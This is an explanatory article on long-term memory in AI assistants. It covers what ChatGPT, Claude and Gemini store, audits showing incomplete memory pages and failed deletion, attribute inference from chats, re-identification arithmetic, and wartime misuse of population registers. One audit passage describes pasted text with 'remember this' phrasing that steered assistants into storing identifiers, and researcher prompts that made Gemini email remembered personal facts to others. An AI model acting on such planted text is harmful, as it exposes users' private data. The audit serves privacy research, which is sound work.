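# Persistent memory in AI assistants: limiting what long-term user profiles can be used for

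## How assistants remember users, and who could misuse the record

In an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, memory is whatever the system keeps about a user after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. The language model itself doesn't store this information, because a chat doesn't change the model. It works only from the prompt, which is the text it receives with each request. To provide memory, the company's software stores text about the user and adds some of it to later prompts.

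With persistent memory, a person with a complicated job or an allergy only has to explain it once. After months of use, though, the stored text amounts to a longitudinal profile, a picture of the person that builds up over many conversations and can include facts the person never stated but a reader could infer. The company that runs the assistant (the operator) holds that profile or at least processes it. Anyone who designs or evaluates such a memory needs to know what the operator, a government or an attacker could do with it years after the conversations.

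### One remark, from chat to deletion

Suppose someone wants help planning the month and types, "I start night shifts again after my surgery." The sentence contains a work schedule and a medical fact, and products treat the two differently.

The software keeps the chat unless the user has chosen a temporary or incognito mode. Whether it also writes a memory depends on the product. According to OpenAI's post *Dreaming* (June 2026), ChatGPT's original memory feature took notes only during the conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip, so it would often have missed a passing remark. Claude now adds to a set of short topic files while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It would probably record the night shifts in a file on the user's work, but it would leave out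 the surgery, because it keeps health, beliefs and similar subjects out of memory unless the user switches them on. By contrast, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini may personalise its answers with sensitive information from a user's chats whenever the Memory setting is on.

Anthropic's default applies to memory but not to chat transcripts, so a surgery mentioned in an old chat remains there. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes chat search as a separate feature that is on by default for paying users. If a subscriber asks about the operation months later, chat search may well retrieve the earlier mention.

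The next step is summarising. ChatGPT does this with a background process, which OpenAI named dreaming, that combines material from many chats into a current account of the user. The process also rewrites entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a trip the user took in July 2026. The process could likewise turn the remark into a note that the user went back to night work in the spring after an operation. It could also combine that note with material from other chats about sleep or knee exercises, producing a record that the user never typed in one place.

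In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print such a summary. It contained long dated paragraphs about Willison's programming, home town, cooking and fondness for pelicans. It then listed metadata, including the account's age in weeks, the phone model, the average message length, and a count of recent messages that the system had rated as good or bad interactions.

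Stored information can affect an answer only if the software adds it to the new prompt. The software can paste in a ready-made summary at the start of every chat. Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, concluded that ChatGPT did this in 2025. Or it can search old chats when a question seems to call for it and add the passages that match, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude's chat search does this and shows each search as it happens. ChatGPT now looks for stored context when it is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. With a pasted summary, the prompt could mention the user's surgery while they ask about tax. That can be tactless, and it is also a security risk, because an attacker who can steer a conversation can try to extract whatever its prompt contains.

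Users often welcome the use of remembered details, as when someone who works nights asks for a week of dinners and gets meals that suit that schedule. The use can also be unexpected. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, the picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", Willison's home town, which had come up in earlier chats. ChatGPT may also use remembered details, such as location or diet, in web search queries, which sends part of the profile outside the conversation.

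Deleting a memory or chat can leave copies of the information behind. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the system bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the underlying information. To delete it, the user has to remove the saved memory, the entry in the summary, the chat, and any file or connected app that repeats it. OpenAI may then keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat in Claude doesn't delete the memory entries that came from it. Deleting a chat in Gemini stops the system from using it to personalise answers, but if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years.

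### Four stores, and how much of them a user can see

Those stages draw on four kinds of memory, which most products combine.

| Kind of memory | How it arises | What the user can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The user asks for them, or the system notes them during a chat | The whole list, with controls to edit and delete |
| Automatic summaries | Software combines and updates material from past chats | An overview in ChatGPT, which can omit details; individual topic files in Claude |
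| Searchable chat history | Ordinary use | Every transcript, and sometimes a link to the passages behind an answer |
| Connected mail, files and apps | The user links an account | The originals in the other app, but only part of what the assistant has taken from them |

Users are most likely to be misled by summaries. OpenAI describes its summary page as a high-level view, which may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for display. ChatGPT may still be able to use the surgery even if it is missing from the page. The source labels under ChatGPT's answers may not show every factor either. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that users can see exactly what Claude remembers, topic by topic. Google more recently added a summary page that users can edit (Tom's Guide, *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*, 11 November 2026).

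### How products reached this form

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April as a list of saved facts. The list was separate from the chats, and OpenAI warned in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that deleting a chat would not erase its memories. According to the timeline in Gaertner's essay *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026), Google gave Gemini a similar "Saved info" feature in November 2024 and let it refer to past chats in February 2025. ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past chats on 10 April 2025, and free users started to get this on 3 June. Gaertner writes that OpenAI first marketed memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By April 2025, Microsoft was advertising an assistant that remembers "who you are", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking forward to systems that get to know people over their lives.

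Anthropic added memory later. When Claude gained chat search in August 2025, a spokesperson said the feature was not persistent memory and would not build a user profile, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. The spokesperson was describing only chat search and made no promise about later features. Claude's paying users had memory by early 2026, and Anthropic extended it to free users on 2 March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

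MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) describes a tool from the same launch that imports memories from rival assistants without the rival companies' cooperation. The user gives the old assistant a prompt from Anthropic that asks it to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned, in the user's own words where possible, then pastes the reply into Claude. Google released its own version on 26 March, and Google's *Make the switch* added the import of whole chat histories. A profile can now move between companies in minutes, and the original stays where it was until the user deletes it.

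The data connected to assistants also grew. Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026) says that Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini work across a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube, became free for everyone in the United States that month. OpenAI released a new version of dreaming in June. By late summer Claude's chats shared one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office tasks.

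Most of these memory features are now on by default. Claude's memory starts on for every personal plan and for members of most organisations that joined on or after 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves. When Google brought Gemini's use of past chats to Canada, it announced that the setting would be on by default. PPC Land reported the same for the United Kingdom, where the rollout began on 29 April 2026. Google also keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period. OpenAI's help page doesn't list a default for ChatGPT on personal accounts. The latest clear statement is from June 2025, when BGR found saved memories on by default everywhere except in the EU. However, Gemini uses mail and photos only after the user grants access.

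### Who could turn the record against the user

The operator can access the most data: transcripts, memories, material from connected apps, and usage data of the sort that Willison found. Anthropic encrypts stored memory entries, which helps if somebody steals a disk, but its own servers still have to read the entries to use them. At Google, human reviewers, including some who work for outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats. Google removes the link to the account before sending chats to contractors, but a chat's contents can still identify its author. Turning off activity saving shortens the exposure, but Google still keeps chats for 72 hours and may still use reviewers for safety. OpenAI may train models on personal users' chats and memories while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on.

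Employers can have some access to what a workplace assistant remembers about their employees. Anthropic states that an organisation's owners cannot view a member's individual memories, but the standard exports of conversation history include them.

The company operating the assistant may also be sold or go bankrupt. Whoever acquires the company or its assets would take over the stored user records and the means to read them, and might want to use them for different purposes.

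Governments can seek any user data that the operator can read. Google lists legal process and enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini data, and Anthropic reserves the right to retain content where the law requires it. A government might request data from one account, or it might request a list of all users who share a characteristic, such as everyone in a region who has mentioned a certain operation. Automatic summaries would make it easier to compile such a list because they put scattered remarks into consistent wording. Courts and statutes determine which requests succeed.

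An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems could reach many users' records at once. An attacker who gets into a single account, through a stolen password or an unlocked phone, needs hardly any skill to steal its memories, because the prompts that users rely on to export them work for the attacker too. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests a one-sentence prompt that makes Claude write out its memories word for word.

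Apps that the user has connected also belong on this list. Google warns that it does not monitor or secure custom third-party apps, and that connecting one may expose data, passwords and devices. Gemini can send an app data to complete a task, and deleting the chat in Gemini does not delete the app's copy. Even if the app was trustworthy when the user linked it, its owner can later sell it or lose its data in a breach.

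### Promises, rules and bounds

Protections against these parties are of three kinds, which differ mainly in what it takes to undo them.

A promise is a company's statement about its own conduct. Google tells users that it is not using their Gemini chats to show them ads and that it will inform them clearly if this changes, so it acknowledges that the practice could change. Claude's default on health is also a promise, since it depends on a filter that Anthropic runs and can alter.

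Such statements can change quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic told organisations on its help page that switching memory off would immediately and permanently delete every member's entries. By late November it had changed the page to say that switching memory off deletes nothing, that Claude can use the entries again if an owner switches it back on, and that members cannot view or delete them in the meantime. The change may have a good reason, such as preventing people from losing entries by accident. But an organisation that had relied on the August wording would still have entries it thought it had deleted.

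A legal rule binds the company whether or not it agrees, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Under EU and UK data protection law, Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, and users may withdraw that consent. The setting was already switched on when it reached British users, which may be hard to reconcile with relying on consent. Legal rules apply only within their jurisdiction, and legislatures can amend them. The same legal system can also compel the company to hand over data.

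A mathematical or cryptographic bound limits what someone can learn, whatever that person intends and whatever a court orders, as long as its assumptions hold. Differential privacy is a mathematical bound that caps how much any output may depend on one person's data. Anthropic's product has a small cryptographic example. Business customers on its Enterprise plan can manage their own encryption keys, but chat search then stops working, because software that cannot read the encrypted chats cannot search them for the user or anyone else. How much this protects against Anthropic itself depends on when its servers can use the key. Encryption in storage does not protect the text while the model is reading it to answer. Trusted enclaves, hardware-isolated parts of a computer meant to be inaccessible even to the machine's owner, are an attempt to protect the text during that time.

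## Taking stock of what is stored and what it reveals

Before choosing protections, a designer or evaluator needs an inventory of what the system stores, what the user can see, what someone could infer, and what remains after deletion. For the remark about night shifts and surgery, the system might store a transcript and a line in a summary but show the user only the transcript. Someone could infer a shortlist of likely occupations from the remark, and copies might remain after the user deletes it. Companies publish little of this information, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who collected real users' data or set up test accounts.

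### What ChatGPT wrote down about real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT accounts. The entries came from 65 of the 80 people who had requested their full histories under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them to research. The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found them in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detectable request.

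A language model then labelled the entries and found personal data in 28% of them, under the GDPR's broad definition, which counts even a name. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) described that 28% as sensitive data, but the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, appeared in only 7% of entries. Still, 35 of the 65 people had at least one entry in those categories. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember such information unless asked. These percentages are rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

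The same study found psychological information in 52% of entries. Most of it concerned what people wanted, which can be as ordinary as having more energy, but one entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A model acting as judge rated 77% of entries as stating or paraphrasing what users had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That note is harmless, but inferring traits from questions in the same way could turn a question about a relative's symptoms into a note about the user's own health.

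Dash and colleagues recruited volunteers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly all came from Europe or the United States. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so they probably have more memory entries than most users. But people with very sensitive histories may have declined to donate them, so the study could understate what the most exposed users have in memory.

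A larger study gives some support to the main finding. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified 95% of entries as automatic, even after searching for requests to save information in several languages and allowing for misspellings. Their figure for health, 41% of entries, needs more careful interpretation, because over 60% of those entries contained details such as age or occupation that had given context to a health question, and the classifier assigned no privacy risk to 82% of all entries. But 135 entries concerned stigmatised conditions. Zaman and Hoque also give examples of a passing complaint being stored as a lasting description, such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough".

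Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports 703 entries about identifiable people other than the user, in exports that appear to come from the same donors. The entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. An inventory that lists only the account holder's data will miss these people. They can't look at the memory or delete anything from it, and most presumably don't know it exists.

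All three analyses cover ChatGPT's older list of saved facts, because the exports contained it. They don't cover the summaries that OpenAI's newer background process writes.

### An audit of five assistants

An export can't show what a company keeps outside it. To get around this, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two personas with 83 attributes each, ranging from diet and job history to Social Security numbers and self-harm. They opened free accounts for them on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. In June and July 2026, their software held conversations in these accounts that worked the attributes into ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

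To isolate long-term memory, the researchers deleted the chats and left the memory in place. They read the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about every attribute by name. An attribute counted as stored if any of these methods revealed it. Then they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 99% of a 500-answer sample.

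| Assistant | Attributes stored | Shown on the memory page | Revealed when asked by name | Correct answers before and after deleting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0%, then 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26%, then 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8%, then 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3%, then 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1%, then 0.6% |

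The first three columns of figures give shares of the 83 attributes. The last column gives the share of individual answers to direct questions that contained the right value. This share is lower because an attribute counted as stored even if it came up only once in repeated questioning. Replika's two approximate figures are derived from the published averages.

On average, questions about named attributes revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory pages showed. Much of this gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed nothing. Google has since added a summary page, so Gemini's result is probably out of date. ChatGPT's page showed about half of what the researchers found altogether. For Claude the average gap was zero, but the page and the answers covered slightly different attributes, and about five of the 83 came up only in answers. This is a small exception to Anthropic's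 claim that users can see exactly what Claude remembers, although the product may have changed since the test.

It is therefore worth asking an assistant what it has stored about a user, but a denial is weak evidence that the information is absent. In one test, Copilot denied having the user's birth date, then supplied it in response to a differently worded prompt.

Wording also affected what the assistants stored. In a second set of accounts, the personas pasted in emails and documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. Copilot's storage rate rose from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude had stored no identifiers from the ordinary conversations, but it stored half of those in the pasted text, including phone numbers and email addresses.

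Deletion reduced what the assistants revealed, but each of the five still revealed some facts in at least one test. Averaged over both sets of accounts and both direct and manipulative prompts, the share of answers that still contained a correct fact was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. Deleting Copilot's memory made almost no difference after ordinary conversations, yet in the accounts with pasted text only 1.9% of direct questions still got a correct answer. The researchers describe deleting ChatGPT's chats and saved memories but don't mention its automatic summary, which may have kept some of the facts. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had already found in July 2025 that chatbots could sometimes resurface deleted memories.

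Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Jarin and colleagues chose rare values and unusual combinations to make this unlikely, and ChatGPT seems unlikely to have guessed a persona's ulcerative colitis or H-1B visa approval, both of which it produced after deletion. But it also produced relationship status, alcohol use and household details, where a plausible guess will often be right. Asking the same questions of an account that never received the facts would measure the effect of guessing, but the paper describes no such control. Without one, the rates near zero for Claude and Gemini could be chance, though ChatGPT's 26.7% is much harder to explain that way.

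The audit also used only two personas. The published counts are out of 83 attributes, not 166, so the researchers seem to have pooled the personas and counted an attribute as stored if either one's account revealed it. The audit is good evidence that memory pages can be incomplete and that deletion can fail, but weaker evidence for ranking the products, particularly where they differ by a few points.

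A last experiment tested whether remembered information could leave the product. The researchers tested only Gemini, because it was the only assistant that would send emails without further help. They switched on all memory and used the accounts that had received pasted text. They counted a leak when an attribute reached the recipient's inbox without having appeared in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use, but the leaks do show that the fourth column must include copies outside the assistant.

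### What ordinary text gives away

Even a complete list of stored facts doesn't show everything a profile reveals, because a reader can work out things that nobody wrote down. This is called attribute inference, and it used to require software trained for each attribute, usually age or gender. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that general-purpose language models could do it without special training. They put the comments of 520 Reddit users into a fixed prompt and asked for eight attributes, including location, income, occupation and relationship status. One commenter had complained about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

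The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers. The accuracy figures cover only attributes that a careful person could work out, because the researchers got the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. They had also picked forums where people were likely to discuss themselves. The lower cost matters most for stored memory, because few people would pay someone to read a stranger's old messages for hours, but a model can read millions of histories.

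Later studies used actual chat histories, with answers from the users. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a model had flagged as an explicit statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked the same model to infer three attributes from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For the typical user whose country or gender the model got right, the first 5% of the history was enough.

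The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male or Western, and people who wrote fluent English as American. It correctly identified only half of the women, about half of the Pakistani users, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An operator or government that searched inferred profiles for people with some characteristic would therefore get a list that included many of the wrong people, who might have no idea why they were on it.

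Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) reports on small text classifiers trained on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. The users came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). The classifiers sorted people into three levels of each trait and did better than chance in several cases, with up to 60% accuracy. They worked best for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. This accuracy is useful for targeting messages at thousands of people but too unreliable for judging one person.

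In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation about mental health. Most conversations will reveal less, but an assistant with persistent memory can draw on many of them. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of messages. On average, the first half of a user's history contained 52% of the messages with disclosures, so an assistant that keeps twice as much history would hold almost twice as many disclosures.

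Long-term profiles can also become outdated as people change. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models maintain profiles of more than 7,000 users of Chinese social media, revising each profile as new posts arrived. After each update, the model had to pick the user's next interests from a list in which a quarter of the options were right. The best model found 52% of the right options, compared with 24% for random choice. The most common mistake was to keep interests that had lapsed. The study tracked only hobbies and topics of interest, over a single month, but the same mistake in an assistant's memory could leave a user on record as pregnant, in debt or looking for another job long after that had stopped being true.

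### How few facts identify a person

Removing the name from a profile helps only if the remaining facts fit many people. Identifying information is usually measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of people who might fit. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. A fact true of a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fact shared by one person in eight supplies three.

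Suppose a memory describes a 47-year-old nurse who lives in a town of 80,000 people and has ulcerative colitis. The shares below are illustrative round numbers.

| Fact | Share of everyone | Bits on its own | Share of those who still fit | Bits it adds | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 80,000 |
| Is 47 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 1,000 |
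| Is a nurse | 1 in 250 | 8.0 | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 25 |
| Has ulcerative colitis | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 1 in 250 | 8.0 | 0.1 |

Together, the facts supply 36.2 bits, more than the 33 required. This total counts each fact's share among the people who still fit the earlier facts. Adding up the bits that each fact supplies on its own gives 39.9, which is too high because the facts aren't independent. The worldwide share of nurses counts children and retired people, so nurses are more common among 47-year-olds, especially in a town with a large hospital. Once the searcher knows the town and the age, learning the occupation rules out fewer people than it would have at the start. The last row means that a search for this description would match an average of 0.1 people by chance, so if one such nurse exists, there is about a 90% chance that nobody else in the world fits.

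A fact adds much less information when it is closely related to facts already known. If one person in 20 works nights, knowing that the user does provides 4.3 bits on its own. But if half of the town's 25 nurses of that age work nights, it adds only one bit and narrows the group to 12 or 13 people. The user's country adds nothing once the town is known. Inferred facts also provide less information than stated ones because they may be wrong and are often vague. Knowing someone's age only to within a ten-year range, rather than exactly, loses about 3.3 bits.

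Once a set of facts singles someone out, a searcher still needs another source that links some of those facts to a name. Few public lists include illnesses, but towns, ages and jobs are easier to look up. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work by Latanya Sweeney which found that location, gender and date of birth could uniquely identify about half of the US population, and American voter records can supply the names. Garimella gives an example closer to an assistant's memory, in which a user from Berlin is a senior data engineer at SAP and his wife, Maria, is expecting their second child. None of those entries is remarkable by itself, but Garimella thinks two LinkedIn searches would probably find the person.

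## What the misuse of population registers teaches a designer

Anyone looking for Garimella's Berlin engineer would have to match a job and a first name to a public profile. A population register removes that step because it holds the name and address beside the other facts. Governments built registers and censuses for administration, planning and welfare, and some later used them for forced removal and murder. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases, six of them from the Holocaust, in which officials misused population data for major human rights abuses or tried to collect more when misuse was very likely.

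Seltzer, a statistician, and Anderson, a historian, distinguish three levels of detail. Microdata are records about identifiable people. Mesodata are totals for areas so small that officials can act on them in the field. Macrodata are totals for large areas, which are useful for policy and propaganda but seldom for field operations. The Dutch case depended mainly on microdata, and the American one began with mesodata.

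### The Netherlands: from municipal cards to deportation lists

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 each resident had an individual card, and residents had to report every change of address. That year H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics bureau, praised the new system for following each person "from cradle to grave" and for the social research it would make possible. According to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), the cards also recorded whether someone belonged to one of the two Jewish congregations.

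Germany invaded in May 1940 and gained control of the administration, including the registers. The occupiers first wanted mayors to compile a separate register of Jews from the existing cards. J. L. Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, advised against it. The cards showed religion, whereas the Nazi definition of a Jew depended on grandparents, and he warned that tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would take years.

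So the occupiers made people supply the missing field themselves. Their January 1941 order, which Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces as *Regulation of the Reichskommissar concerning the obligatory registration of people*, applied to anyone with even one Jewish grandparent. Nearly 161,000 people registered, and the occupiers classed 140,001 of them as fully Jewish. Very few refused. Tammes explains that many people assumed officials could find the same facts in government files or congregation lists anyway.

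Clerks then made the new field easy to search. They marked the cards of people classed as fully Jewish with a J and fixed a small clip to the top, so that someone opening a drawer could see at once which cards to pull. The J also appeared on the identity card that every citizen had to carry from the summer of 1941. In 1942 the authorities told municipalities in most provinces to send the office in charge of deportation five copies of an alphabetical list of Jewish residents, written in German with exact current addresses. Most Jews received a summons at the listed address, or police came to the door.

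One of the totals from the registration also did harm by itself. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 people classed as fully Jewish appeared to have a non-Jewish spouse, which the inspectorate thought was too many. Jews in mixed marriages were exempt from deportation, so the occupiers demanded a second declaration, and by late November 1942 only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes thinks thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted the mixed marriages.

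The occupiers also found uses for less sensitive fields, such as birth year, which few people would have thought dangerous. In December 1942, according to Wageningen45's *Theft of the population register, Wageningen 1943*, they ordered the inspectorate to let employment officials extract the details of all Dutch men born between 1918 and 1922, whom they wanted for labour in Germany.

### Destroying the cards

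On 27 March 1943 nine members of a resistance group, most of them in police uniform, talked their way into the Amsterdam registry. They sedated the guards, emptied filing cabinets onto the floor, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. The group forged identity cards, which officials could detect by checking them against the register.

The resistance attack on Amsterdam's population register completely destroyed only 15% of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* adds that many cards survived because they were tightly packed in their cabinets, although water from the fire hoses ruined a few thousand more documents. Even so, officials couldn't use the archive for a long time, and those in contact with the resistance used the disorder to insert false entries.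 The Germans shot twelve people for their part in the attack.

By then the deportations had been running for eight months. The inspectorate also kept copies, in the form of receipts for issued identity cards with photographs and signatures, in a villa called Kleykamp in The Hague, where police could quickly verify any card, according to Anne Frank House. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* recounts that a resistance agent asked London in December 1943 to bomb the building. The Royal Air Force did so the following April, destroying most of the original 1941 registration forms and killing 59 employees, including some who had been sabotaging the checks.

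Even a deliberate effort by the state to destroy records left copies behind. After the liberation, the Dutch government told municipalities to send in every card marked with a J so that it could be destroyed, but many town halls had kept duplicates of the lists they had compiled for the German police. Sixty years later, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) used those duplicates to work out who had survived.

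### How much the registers explain

About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the registers explain. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes summarises, gave most weight to the efficient Dutch bureaucracy, particularly its near-complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson also think the registers were important. They point out that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, which they think is best explained by the refugees avoiding registration.

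Croes's data don't support that last argument. Hardly anyone is known to have refused to register, and outside Amsterdam German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Their higher survival rate in Amsterdam may have another explanation, since many German Jews there held positions on the Jewish Council, through which they could delay deportation.

Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, argue that the main causes were not the population register. The German police had almost complete control of deportations from the Netherlands. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which discouraged people from hiding, and then withdrew them one by one. Networks that helped people hide developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already rounded up most Dutch Jews. Belgium also had a register of Jews, with addresses that municipalities kept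 up to date, yet the share who survived there ranged from 35% in Antwerp to 65% in Liège.

Tammes tested whether registration was essential by comparing death rates in 21 occupied or collaborating territories, grouped by whether registration came before deportation, came late or only in part, or never took place. Death rates tended to be higher where it never took place, the opposite of what we would expect if registration had been essential, although the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.196). In Lithuania and Ukraine, the killing squads needed no lists because Jews often lived close together and local collaborators pointed them out. Denmark was the exception. It had no registration and more than 90% of its Jews survived, but they also had a leaked warning and boats to Sweden.

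Survival varied widely within the Netherlands too, from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland, even though every municipality cooperated and used the same kind of register. Officials in Zeeland had even started making lists earlier than those in the rest of the country.

These comparisons show that registration was neither necessary for mass murder nor enough to ensure it, but they can't show how much it helped. Every Dutch municipality had the same register, so comparing municipalities can't show what would have happened without one. The eastern territories differed from western Europe in so many ways that 21 cases are too few to isolate a single cause. Tammes also accepts that the high Dutch death rate seems to be partly due to registration, and that the 1942 lists helped the Germans organise deportations. A designer should therefore assume that a searchable store of personal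 facts makes persecution easier and faster. Without the store, a determined state can still do great harm, but it has to work harder and some people gain time to escape.

### The United States: tables first, names later

The 1940 US census recorded each person's name, address and race. A 1929 statute, which Anderson and Seltzer (2006) identify as the law in force before the war, promised confidentiality. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of a series of special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military on the West Coast counts by census tract, roughly a neighbourhood. It later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal. The government interned about 120,000 people,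 most of them US citizens.

None of those tables contained a name, but officials didn't need to identify individuals in advance because the removal orders applied to everyone of Japanese ancestry in an area. They needed to know where to post notices, how many soldiers and buses to send, and how many people the camps would have to hold. Once they reached the right streets, they could find people by requiring families to report or by asking the neighbours.

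Suppose that 2,000 people in a city of 1,000 blocks belong to the targeted group, and a table shows that 1,600 of them live on 40 blocks. Officials who visit only those blocks cover 4% of the city and reach 80% of the group. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the counts identified nobody but showed which blocks to go to. Small random errors would hardly have mattered, because a block with 40 targeted residents is still worth a visit if the table gives 37 or 43. The noise in modern census tables therefore offers limited protection against this use, since it is meant to hide individuals, not concentrations of people.

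How detailed a population count must be to become dangerous depends on the place and the intended use. Seltzer and Anderson note that a single figure for a small village may be enough to act on, while a figure for a large city has to be broken down by ward or block. The Amsterdam statistics office produced such a breakdown in May 1941, when it mapped how the city's Jewish residents were distributed. Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces the map.

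The Census Bureau released the census tables while the confidentiality law still applied. The law changed with Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, approved on 27 March 1942, which set aside census confidentiality and allowed the Commerce Secretary to release individual records, as Anderson and Seltzer describe in their history of the legislation. The Bureau had helped lobby for the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). Its director, J. C. Capt, had been willing to ignore the old law before the bill reached Congress, so that defence officials could check census information on individual Japanese Americans.

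For decades the Bureau denied having released individual records. Seltzer and Anderson still had no firm evidence to the contrary in 2001, but they found it in 2007. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the Bureau had no record of any release, but the chief clerk of the Commerce Department had kept correspondence about such requests. In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt, requested a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. The list it received contained names, addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations, according to The Honolulu Advertiser.

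The release was legal under the 1942 Act, as Fordham University, Seltzer's employer, acknowledged when it announced the finding. The evidence shows that a promise made to respondents in 1940 lasted less than two years, and that the public didn't learn of one breach for more than sixty years. It covers only the Washington area, so it doesn't show that officials used individual census records for the West Coast removal. The wartime provision expired in 1947, but Anderson writes that Congress didn't repeal most of the language authorising individual releases until 1976.

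### Other registers, other purposes

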